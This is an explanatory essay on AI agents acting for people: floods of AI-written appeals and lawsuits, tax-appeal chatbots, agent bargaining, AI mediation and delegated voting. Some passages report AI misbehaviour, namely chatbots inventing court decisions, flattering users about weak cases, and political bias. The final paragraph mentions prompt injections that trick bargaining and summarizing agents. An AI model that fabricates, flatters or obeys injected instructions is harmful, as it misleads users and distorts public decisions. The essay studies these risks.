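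Longer appeals can have the same effect. If only 90 appeals arrive a week but each takes 30% longer to read, the staff can decide just 77, and the backlog grows by 13 a week even though the number of appeals hasn't risen. Schmitz and colleagues call this qualitative flooding, and they call a rise in the number of requests quantitative flooding. A limit of one appeal per fine might help with quantitative flooding, but it wouldn't prevent someone from sending a 60-page letter.

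### Eighty-four possible floods

Schmitz and colleagues looked for evidence that flooding is already happening in 13 areas of government across 12 countries. They used an AI model to list 2,288 services that might be affected, then used further AI calls to search for evidence and criticize it. A human reviewer made the final decisions. They kept a case only if AI could plausibly have made requests easier to submit, there was evidence that requests had changed, and an official or a reputable outside source had attributed the change to AI. In total, 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions met these criteria, fewer than 4% of the candidates.

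Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely blamed AI for a 55% rise in cases in 2025. Some of the letters they received ran to more than 4,000 pages. Australia's government cited a wave of AI-written requests for official documents when it considered charging for them. In Brazil, people applied for disability benefits with medical certificates that AI had made up. British councils and other public bodies report more and longer complaints, with no extra money to deal with them, according to TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer’*.

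In 87% of the 84 cases, the cause was easily produced, legally sophisticated text. Requests had become longer or more complicated in 90% of cases and more numerous in 60%. Schmitz and colleagues found no clear sign of agents navigating government websites on their own. Their figures for the number of requests end in 2025, before personal AI agents became a consumer product. An agent that also fills out the form, tracks the deadline and replies to a rejection removes more effort than a chatbot does, so the number of requests could still rise a good deal.

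None of this proves that AI caused any particular surge. The number of requests also depends on the economy and on changes in the rules, and in some services it began rising before ChatGPT came out. Only 25 of the 84 cases have figures on requests over time. Schmitz and colleagues included only services with a possible surge, so they can't say what share of services has had one. They may have missed many surges, because officials can recognize AI in a long letter but not in a form with short boxes.

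Officials themselves made the connection to AI in 58 of the cases. Schmitz and colleagues argue that if AI wasn't involved, many officials and experts in different countries must have made the same mistake independently. The argument is reasonable, but the mistakes wouldn't be entirely independent. Officials everywhere have read the same news about AI, and those whose offices have fallen behind may find AI a convenient explanation.

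### Which services are most exposed

Schmitz and colleagues also propose a risk matrix that scores a service on 13 factors. Some affect how likely flooding is, such as how good and widely available agents are, how easily they can use the service's website, how much effort an application used to take, and how much a successful one is worth. Others affect how bad flooding would be. An office with standardized data can absorb a surge more easily than one with paper files, and an office legally required to answer every request can't stop responding when it is overwhelmed.

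They expect the greatest near-term risk in services that offer a lot of money and have relied on complexity to limit the number of filings, such as courts and tax offices. Annual tax returns are less exposed in one respect, because each person can file only one a year. The matrix is based mostly on theory and earlier surges, and nobody has tested how well it predicts which services will be overwhelmed.

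A surge in claims can strain a budget that assumes many people won't claim what they are entitled to. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions, for example, bases its benefit budgets on how many people have claimed in the past. Suppose 100,000 people qualify for a $1,000 grant and 60,000 usually apply, so the government sets aside $60 million. If agents raise the number to 90,000, the grants will cost $90 million, even if software processes every form instantly. The government would be $30 million short, but the 30,000 new claimants would only be receiving what the law already promised them. Whether a government should try to stop a surge therefore depends on whether the new claimants are entitled to the money.

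### Lawsuits without lawyers

The best data come from US federal courts, which have almost no way to expand. Congress sets the number of judges, courts can't refuse cases wholesale, and current guidance forbids judges to use AI to draft opinions. Anyone may sue without a lawyer ("pro se"). Federal courts charge $405 to file, about twice the fee in a typical state court, and hold complaints to stricter standards than state courts do.

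Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million civil cases filed since 2005, leaving out those brought by prisoners. For almost two decades, people without lawyers accounted for about 11% of cases. Their share rose to 14.5% in the 2024 fiscal year and 16.8% in 2025. The number of their cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490.

The number of cases with lawyers did not fall, which suggests that most of the additional plaintiffs would otherwise not have sued at all, rather than hired a lawyer. The increase was mainly in cases that begin with a well-organized account of what happened, such as civil rights and consumer credit disputes. There was little increase in patent and securities cases, where a plaintiff needs experts and has to litigate for a long time.

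Each case also involves more activity. A case's docket lists every motion, response, order and hearing. By the second quarter of 2025, cases without lawyers were producing 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. Entries per case had risen 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3, so the number of cases must have grown by about 87% to account for the rest. Cases with lawyers had 23% more entries each, so lawyers may be using AI too, or spending more time answering people who do.

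The courts have nevertheless kept up so far, resolving the same proportion of these cases within 180 days as before the pandemic. Docket entries are an imperfect measure of work, because a routine scheduling order and a 300-page motion each count as one. Some of the work is also new, because chatbots sometimes invent earlier court decisions and somebody has to check whether they exist. A database of rulings on improper use of AI recorded 52 in February 2026, up from two in February 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*.

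Shah and Levy expect the effect to be larger in state and local courts, which handle over 90% of civil cases and are cheaper and simpler to use. That is plausible, but they don't yet have the data to show it.

### Whether AI caused the rise

ChatGPT became available across the country at the same time, so there is no comparison group of courts without it. Shah and Levy therefore rely on the timing, the kinds of cases, and the fact that in all but six states, self-represented filings were higher in 2025 than in any year before AI. They also ran 1,600 complaints through a program that detects AI-written text. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, 1% of those from 2023, and 18% of those from early 2026.

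Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the original paper overlooks older reasons why people end up in court without a lawyer. Household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and people who can't pay a credit card bill can't afford a lawyer. In 2025 the federal government also dropped many of its cases on behalf of consumers and froze new civil rights litigation, which left people to sue for themselves. In Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts says that people use AI to write everything, so finding it in a complaint doesn't show that AI caused the lawsuit.

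Tashea's point is correct, but debt is a weak explanation for this rise, because people who fall behind on their debts are mostly defendants. The number of cases with a self-represented plaintiff roughly doubled, from 19,705 a year to 39,167, while the number with only a self-represented defendant fell slightly. The decline in federal enforcement may well explain part of the jump in 2025, but not the rise in the fiscal year that ended in September 2024, before the change of government. Georgetown Law also notes that the accuracy study Shah and Levy cite for the detection program didn't use legal documents. But the program raised only one false alarm in 800 older complaints, which is a test on legal documents, at least for false alarms. AI is probably the largest cause, though nobody can say how many of the extra lawsuits it accounts for.

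### More lawsuits, few wins

In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson found a similar rise and then looked at who was suing and how their cases ended. The study collected 12,842 complaints by people without lawyers, in civil rights cases and cases under various other federal laws. It flagged complaints whose style resembled AI's, with sentences of even length, a varied vocabulary and many of the words that chatbots overuse. This measure is indirect because some people write that way without AI and others edit AI's output. The comparison below covers complaints filed after ChatGPT's release that didn't use a court's standard form.

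| | Flagged as AI-like | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's first case in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Fee waived because of low income | 27.3% | 24.4% |
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Won, if the court ruled for one side | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The differences in fee waivers and wins could be due to chance. The other differences suggest that AI is bringing in new people more than it is helping habitual litigants file more, and that their complaints look more professional but do worse.

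The new plaintiffs don't seem to be mainly the poorest. Self-represented plaintiffs filed an average of 4,152 cases a quarter before ChatGPT and 6,423 afterward, while the share with a fee waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. That works out to an increase of about 31% in cases with a waiver and about 72% in cases without one.

Cohen-Sasson offers several explanations for the poor results. A federal complaint has to state facts that make the claim plausible, and AI is better at adding citations than at working out which facts matter. People with weak cases used to give up because writing a complaint took so much work, and AI has removed that obstacle. A lawyer might also have told them that they had no case, whereas a chatbot tends to agree with its user.

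AI could lower the success rate of lawsuits without harming anybody's case if it leads to a larger share of weak claims. Suppose 100 people used to sue, 40 with strong claims and 60 with weak ones. Half of the strong claimants and 5% of the weak ones got something, so 23 people succeeded. With AI, 200 people sue, 60 with strong claims and 140 with weak ones. At the same success rates for each group, 37 people succeed, or 18.5%. If AI also raises a strong claim's chances from 50% to 60%, 43 succeed, or 21.5%. The overall success rate is still lower than before, even though strong claims have better chances and 20 more people get something. Defendants and judges also have to deal with 80 more weak lawsuits.

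The age of the cases may also explain part of the gap in dismissals. AI-like complaints became more common over time, so the flagged cases are newer on average. Only the quickest of the newest cases have finished, and dismissals tend to be quick. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges that many recent cases are still pending.

Shah and Levy avoid this problem by comparing only cases that could be followed for at least 180 days and that ended within that time. They find little change. Judges dismissed about 60% of these cases before AI and 63% after. Settlements rose from 20% to 23%, outright losses fell from 19% to 13%, and outright wins stayed below 1%. If the newcomers' claims are weaker on average, AI's help may have offset that weakness. Or their claims may be about as good as everyone else's, in which case the old filter kept out strong and weak cases alike.

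The success rate has stayed stable while the number of cases has roughly doubled, so many more people get something. Settlements within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. The data don't include how much the plaintiffs received, and a defendant may pay a small sum just to avoid answering a stream of AI-written motions.

A Law360 Pulse article describes two people who sued without a lawyer and had very different results. Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google, asked about 80 lawyers and legal organizations to sue universities that had rejected his son, but none took the cases. Using AI, he has since won several procedural victories, including partly defeating an attempt to dismiss one of the lawsuits. The other, a woman, filed five or six very long versions of her complaint, apparently with AI. The court struck out most of them and then dismissed the case.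 James Tyminski, whose firm represents the defendant, thinks she would have recovered something with a lawyer.

### Appeals against property taxes

A randomized experiment can separate the effect of AI from differences between people who choose to use it and people who don't. Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2026), in *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI*, ran one in Dallas County, Texas, where homeowners can appeal if they think the county has overvalued their home. All 645 households got a website with information about their property, instructions and evidence they could use in an appeal. Half also got a chatbot, which raised the share who filed an appeal by themselves from 41.4% to 50.5%.

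Everyone had the same information, so the chatbot seems to have helped people judge what they had. According to *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI*, people discussed with it which nearby homes best supported their case. They also spent 17 minutes on the site instead of 12, and more often uploaded their own evidence.

The experiment measured how many people appealed, not how many won. But appeals in Dallas County have saved homeowners about $300 on average, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Is Tax Avoidance By the Wealthy Contagious?*. If the additional appeals saved as much, the chatbot was worth about $27 to each household offered it (9.1% of $300). An appeal also suits a chatbot much better than a federal lawsuit does, because the homeowner needs no legal theory and only has to fill out one form and attach mostly public evidence.

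These households were unusually keen to appeal. They had responded to a postcard about tax appeals, and 41% of them filed even without the chatbot, compared with 8% to 12% of ordinary homeowners in the county. The chatbot might do less for people who would never have visited the site. It also appears to have helped more-advantaged households more, although those estimates are imprecise. In the Argentine experiment with business emails, by contrast, less educated people gained most. Perhaps this is because the homeowners had to decide whether an appeal was worth filing, while the participants in Argentina had no such decision to make.

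Tax appeals are also partly positional, because an owner's savings depend on whether other owners win too. Suppose a town must raise a fixed amount from 100 identical homes, each of which pays $8,000. If half of the owners get their valuations cut by 5%, the town has to raise its tax rate to collect the same total. The owners who appealed now pay about $7,795 and the others about $8,205. If everyone's agent wins the same cut, everyone pays $8,000 again, and the town has handled 100 appeals without changing anyone's bill. Appeals that correct real mistakes, however, divide the tax bill more fairly.

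In Chicago and its suburbs, large reductions that businesses won on appeal raised homeowners' property taxes for 2021 to 2023 by 7%, according to an analysis by the Cook County Treasurer. Much of the burden fell on lower-income, Black and Latino households, who appealed far less often than wealthier white ones. Agents that filed appeals for everybody could undo this transfer from people who don't appeal to people who do, but they would make it larger if they mostly helped people who would have appealed anyway.

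### Whom each response shuts out

An institution that receives more requests than it can handle can discourage them or increase its capacity. Either way, some people with good claims may lose out.

| Response | Whom it discourages | Who may wrongly lose out |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | People with doubtful or small claims | People with good claims and no money |
| Visit to an office | Bulk senders and the half-interested | People who are ill, work long hours or live far away |
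| Identity check with a limit per person | Bulk senders with many accounts | People without documents, or with several real problems |
| Short standard form | People who send hundreds of pages | People whose situation doesn't fit the form |
| Payment without an application | Nobody | People missing from official records |
| AI that decides routine cases | Nobody | People with unusual circumstances |

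Fees are quick to introduce and have many precedents. Los Angeles County has charged a nonrefundable $46 fee for property tax appeals since 2021, with provision for people in financial hardship (Los Angeles County, *Assessment Appeals*). If a successful appeal would save a homeowner $300, paying $46 is worthwhile when the chance of success is above about 15%. For a mansion owner who could save $3,000, the threshold is about 1.5%. A flat fee therefore deters small claims as well as weak ones, while owners of expensive homes can still justify appeals that are unlikely to succeed. Refunding the fee to everyone who wins would help, but people would still need $46 upfront. In many places it is also illegal to charge people for applying for welfare.

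Identity checks let a service limit how often each person applies, which stops someone from sending thousands of requests under invented names. Schmitz and colleagues recommend these checks for the most exposed services, and more than 100 jurisdictions already have some form of digital identity. But the checks won't shorten the parking office's queue if its 130 weekly appeals come from 130 real drivers with one fine each.

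Blocking agents from government websites would restore some of the effort the process used to take, but it would most harm people who can't manage without an agent. For very long letters, a page limit seems fairer, since an agent can keep to one. People without agents may find it harder to be brief, so the office would need to provide a clear form or a person who can help.

Simpler rules remove the effort for everyone, whether or not they have an agent. If the authorities already know who qualifies for a grant, they can pay it without waiting for an application, so there is no queue. They then have to budget for everyone who is entitled to the money, which may be why some governments have kept complicated forms for so long. Getting the first decision right also helps people who don't have an agent. *Fairness Drift* (2026) studied an algorithm adopted by Cook County's assessor that made initial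 valuations less regressive, meaning less prone to overvalue cheap homes relative to expensive ones. Owners of expensive homes appealed more and won larger reductions, but the final valuations still improved by as much as the initial ones, so the reform helped people who never appealed.

Such changes can take years. Of the 84 cases, governments had made it harder to apply in 14, made small improvements to the service in 13 and introduced AI tools in 21. Schmitz and colleagues expect measures like these to prevent most floods from overwhelming a service. They worry that a government that waits until the backlog has formed will only have time for the measures that shut people out.

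An institution can increase its capacity faster by using AI than by redesigning its process. If software decided 40 routine parking appeals a week, the staff would have 90 left, as they did before appeals increased. But if it wrongly rejected 5% of the 40, about 100 drivers a year would have to challenge its decision. Those with agents could do so in minutes, while others might take the rejection as final. The city could instead let the software approve appeals but send every likely rejection to a person. If it could approve 30 of the 130, the staff would have 100 left, the most they can handle. The software's mistakes would then cost the city money rather than deny drivers valid appeals, and some drivers would learn what kind of letter it approves.

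Courts have less room than public services to approve claims, because approving one person's claim means ruling against someone else. Shah and Levy suggest letting federal judges use AI, sending simple cases to magistrate judges or lower courts, or creating a new court that sorts the simplest cases mostly with AI. Any of these would help with the volume of cases, but a plaintiff whose agent has persuaded her that her case is strong may not accept an AI's opinion that it isn't.

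## Agents representing people in collective decisions

Courts and benefits offices apply rules that already exist. Agents could also help people make rules, by bargaining with neighbors' agents or by speaking and voting on their users' behalf.

### Bargaining over noise

The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining took little time and money, a polluter and the people it harms could settle their dispute privately. Transaction costs usually prevent such deals, so governments set one rule for everybody. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that agents could remove most of these costs. In one example, a delivery truck's agent either pays a street's residents a "clean air fee" or reroutes the truck, whichever is cheaper. Obadia (2026), in a program thesis for a British research agency, also expects agents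 to "mobilise, negotiate, and verify on our behalf."

Suppose a bar would gain $500 by staying open until 2 a.m. on Saturday. Each of its ten neighbors would want at least $30 to put up with the noise, or $300 in total. If the neighbors have a right to quiet, the bar's agent can offer them any total between $300 and $500, split evenly, and everyone gains. At $400, each neighbor gains $10 and the bar gains $100.

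If the bar has a right to make noise, the neighbors would have to pay it at least $500 to close, and quiet is worth only $300 to them. The bar stays open in both cases, but each neighbor now loses $30 instead of gaining $10. Bargaining can't settle who should hold the right in the first place. Krier accepts this and would start from existing law, leaving changes to democratic politics.

Now suppose the neighbors have the right to quiet again, and one of them claims to need $200. The other nine want $270 in total, so the bar can still afford the deal, and he makes $170. If he claims $250 instead, the total comes to $520 and the bar closes early, although everyone could have gained from a deal. His agent can't know exactly how much it can demand, and the other nine agents may be inflating their claims too.

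Krier's answer is a bargaining club in which each neighbor privately enters the lowest payment he would accept, and software makes the bar a single offer at a common price. Krier says that exaggerating then can't raise anyone's payment, but this holds only if no neighbor's figure affects the price. If the software uses the highest figure, so that everyone accepts, the neighbor with the highest figure can enter $45 instead of $30 and get $15 more. If the bar offers everyone $40 regardless of what they enter, neighbors have no reason to lie. But a nurse who really needs $60 must then either block the deal or be overruled by the majority, even though the bar could easily have paid her more.

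Krier would also charge people a percentage of whatever price they name. At 10%, a demand for $250 would cost $25. This discourages absurd demands, but the nurse would pay twice as much as her neighbors because her honest price is twice theirs.

Bargaining can also fail because someone is poor. On a slow Tuesday, staying open is worth $280 to the bar, less than the $300 the noise costs the neighbors. If the bar has the right to make noise, the neighbors could pay it $290 to close. But one neighbor, who minds the noise as much as the others do, can spare only $5. The most they can raise is $275, so the bar stays open. If the neighbors had the right to quiet, the bar would close. Krier suggests vouchers to give poor people access to agents, but a voucher for an agent wouldn't help this neighbor pay the bar to close.

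For questions such as the character of a neighborhood, Krier would have agents vote instead, with one vote per person. That protects the neighbor with $5, but it ignores how much each person has at stake. A vote of ten to one could close the bar on Saturday, and the neighbors would give up their payments. Krier would also have the state enforce the deals and forbid things that no payment could make acceptable, such as releasing a pathogen.

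One reader replied to the essay that some transaction costs are useful because overcoming them reveals what people really want. A neighbor who spends an evening at a licensing hearing to object to noise shows that it bothers her. A complaint from her agent is much weaker evidence because it takes her little effort, just as a cover letter written by an agent reveals much less about the applicant.

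### Finding a statement people can accept

Before people can vote, someone has to write the proposals. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Small groups of people in the UK privately wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted possible group statements, and a second predicted how each person would rank them. The system used these predictions to simulate an election. People then ranked the leading statements themselves and criticized the winner, and the system wrote a new set of statements.

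In 75 groups, the AI mediator competed with a participant whom the researchers had trained and promised a bonus for writing popular statements. Group members preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. This is a modest lead, and the human mediators weren't professionals. More interestingly, people's views moved closer together after AI mediation, but not after they exchanged opinions directly.

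The mediator asks people to rank statements instead of rating how strongly they feel. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains that a system that compares strength of feeling may reward people who overstate it, the same problem as with the neighbor who wanted $200. The paper adds that the mediator weighed majority and minority views fairly at first, but gave minorities too much weight after the round of criticism.

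Some critics doubt that agreement is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes their view that people must also be able to trace and contest how a system represents them. Other people may not want to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it, though they hadn't seen what such a system produces.

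### Predicting what someone thinks

People who use the Habermas Machine still state their own opinions, but an agent that votes for its user also has to predict what she would think about questions she has never considered.

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewed 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. A language model then predicted each person's answers to survey questions. In the current version of the study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, the model matched 72.8% of people's answers when given their interviews and their answers to other questions. With only demographic facts such as age and gender, it matched 60.4%, barely better than always guessing the most common answer. When asked again two weeks later, people matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time, so the interviews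 and other answers closed about two-thirds of the gap between the demographic-only predictions and people's own consistency. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites a similar accuracy, about 72%, for models of 2,058 Americans built from long surveys.

Agents with this ability could let people vote on separate policies instead of choosing between candidates' whole programs. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) tested older models on 67 policies from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The models generally predicted people's choices better than the assumption that everyone always prefers the policies of the candidate on their own political side.

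Even an AI that predicts most individuals' votes correctly can get the overall result wrong. Suppose it predicts 1,000 people's votes and gets 150 wrong. The errors cancel out if 75 favor each side, but if 100 favor one side and 50 the other, the first side's predicted share is five percentage points too high.

In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) had AI predict how Americans had voted in 2012, 2016 and 2020, based on each voter's race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 82% to 85% of the time. But it underestimated the Democratic share among men by 8.5 to 10.6 points and overestimated the share among women by 3.3 to 8.6 points, which made the gender gap about three times its real size.

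Asking Claude five times didn't help, because it gave the same answer every time for more than 99% of voters. An instruction to represent racial groups fairly at least doubled the largest racial error in 2012 and 2020. For the 2020 election, hiding voters' gender reduced Claude's largest gender error by 42%, but hiding their race increased the average racial error by about the same percentage. A personal AI agent would have much more information about its user than these short profiles do. In the study by Park and colleagues, such information reduced most such distortions by about half.

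### Speaking for absent users

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of consulting the public. The researchers asked 746 Americans to help divide a budget among four priorities, on topics such as AI and privacy. Each person tried all three methods. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents that played invented people. In another, an agent interviewed them and then took their place in a discussion of the same kind. In the third, they gave their views to a single AI that wrote the budget alone. On average, people rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they spoke for themselves, 6.9 when an agent spoke for them and 6.1 with the single AI. No other humans joined the discussions, but when asked to compare using an agent with talking to other humans, participants were evenly split.

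The researchers also ran 5,947 discussions among agents representing invented people. An agent moved the budget closer to its user's wishes if the user had told it to write longer messages, cooperate less or state exact numbers. Agents that spoke later and agents built on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence. If everyone learned this, they could all tell their agents to write more and cooperate less, and nobody would gain an advantage. A limit on how much each agent may write would at least help with the long messages.

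Habermolt is a public website where agents can join discussions without asking their users each time. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) examines the site's first 140 discussions, which contained 2,404 opinions. When agents wrote from their stored notes, their opinions had an average similarity of 0.745, where 1 would mean identical in meaning. When agents interviewed their users about the topic before writing, the average was 0.649, though there were only 33 such opinions. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Agents with longer notes were no more distinctive, so the model's own tendencies may be outweighing what it has learned about the user.

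Users can correct anything their agent writes on the site, but only 8 of 91 had ever revised an opinion. The rest may have been satisfied, or may never have looked. The method that best reflected the agents' positions produced rather vague agreed statements, while asking a single AI to be specific produced more practical but less representative proposals.

An imperfect delegate is easier to justify where the user would otherwise have no say. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) proposes that AI represent shareholders in company votes, in which many small investors never take part.

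### Minds that would have changed

People discuss politics partly to work out what they think. If a fifth of them would change their minds after hearing the arguments, an agent that perfectly reported everyone's starting opinions would be wrong about a fifth of their final opinions. The tests of prediction don't measure this error.

Delegation doesn't necessarily stop people from changing their minds. In the budget experiment, people's preferred budgets moved by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they spoke for themselves and 13.9 when an agent spoke for them. Some of that movement would presumably have occurred if they had just answered the same question twice without a discussion. Participants also gave their views immediately before and after each discussion, whereas a user whose agent joins a debate while she sleeps may never read the result. Low and colleagues leave open whether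 she can learn anything from it.

Before casting a final vote, an agent could show its user the best argument against her position and ask whether it changes her mind. This would take some of the time she hoped to save, so she might want it only for issues she cares about.

### Millions of delegates from one provider

A provider of AI agents could influence millions of votes with one update, whereas a human representative who ignores the voters affects only one seat. If ten million people vote and the result is 51 to 49, switching just over 100,000 votes reverses it, and no user could detect this from her own vote. The change could also look reasonable. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) gives an example in which an AI votes differently on behalf of the same person when it is told to serve her long-term interests instead of her present wishes.

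AI agents can have a political tilt that nobody intended. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) cites research in which models took progressive positions when nobody told them whom to represent, and debates between AI agents drifted left even when the agents had opposing roles. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) found that AI could predict most members' votes but struggled to reproduce views that differed from its own leanings.

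Competition between providers only partly protects against biased agents, because a few companies have most of the market and their models can share the same faults. For example, Llama, the other model that Qi and colleagues tested, also exaggerated the gender gap. Auditors could test for bias by giving agents thousands of invented users with known opinions, much as researchers tested flight recommendations. A stronger safeguard is to have agents advise and people vote. This limits what a provider can do without users noticing, though conversations with AI can also shift voters' attitudes.

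### One person, many agents

Sharp and colleagues warn that people with many agents could overwhelm public consultations. Suppose 500 residents comment on a plan for a new road, and a developer's agents send 2,000 comments in favor from invented residents. The developer would account for 80% of the responses. Sharp and colleagues add that ordinary citizens could use agents to draft proposals and run campaigns.

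Proof of personhood is meant to prevent this by showing that a distinct human stands behind each account or agent. World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, scans people's irises and gives each person digital proof that they are a unique human. In March 2026 it released AgentKit, which lets people pass that proof on to their agents (Snow, 2026, *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*). The road consultation could then accept comments from any number of agents but count only one response per person. Ordinary logins offer less protection because one person can run many agents behind them (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026).

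The system works only if most people join it. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that World has struggled to sign up everyday internet users. If the city required World's proof and only a tenth of residents had it, the rest couldn't comment. The city could also accept a voter registration or an identity check at a library, as long as it could tell when the same person used two methods.

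Proof that a person exists doesn't show that she holds the opinion her agent submits. The developer could pay 600 residents $20 each to lend their proofs, and the $12,000 total would be small compared with the price of a road. A secret ballot makes buying votes risky because the buyer can't check how anyone voted, but an agent's log of its actions could let the buyer check.

A single verified person could also attack the AI that summarizes the comments. Gudiño-Rosero tested AI that writes consensus statements against prompt injections, the kind of hidden instructions that tricked bargaining agents. These instructions can amplify one opinion or suppress another, so a consultation that counts every person once may still need to protect the AI that summarizes their comments.
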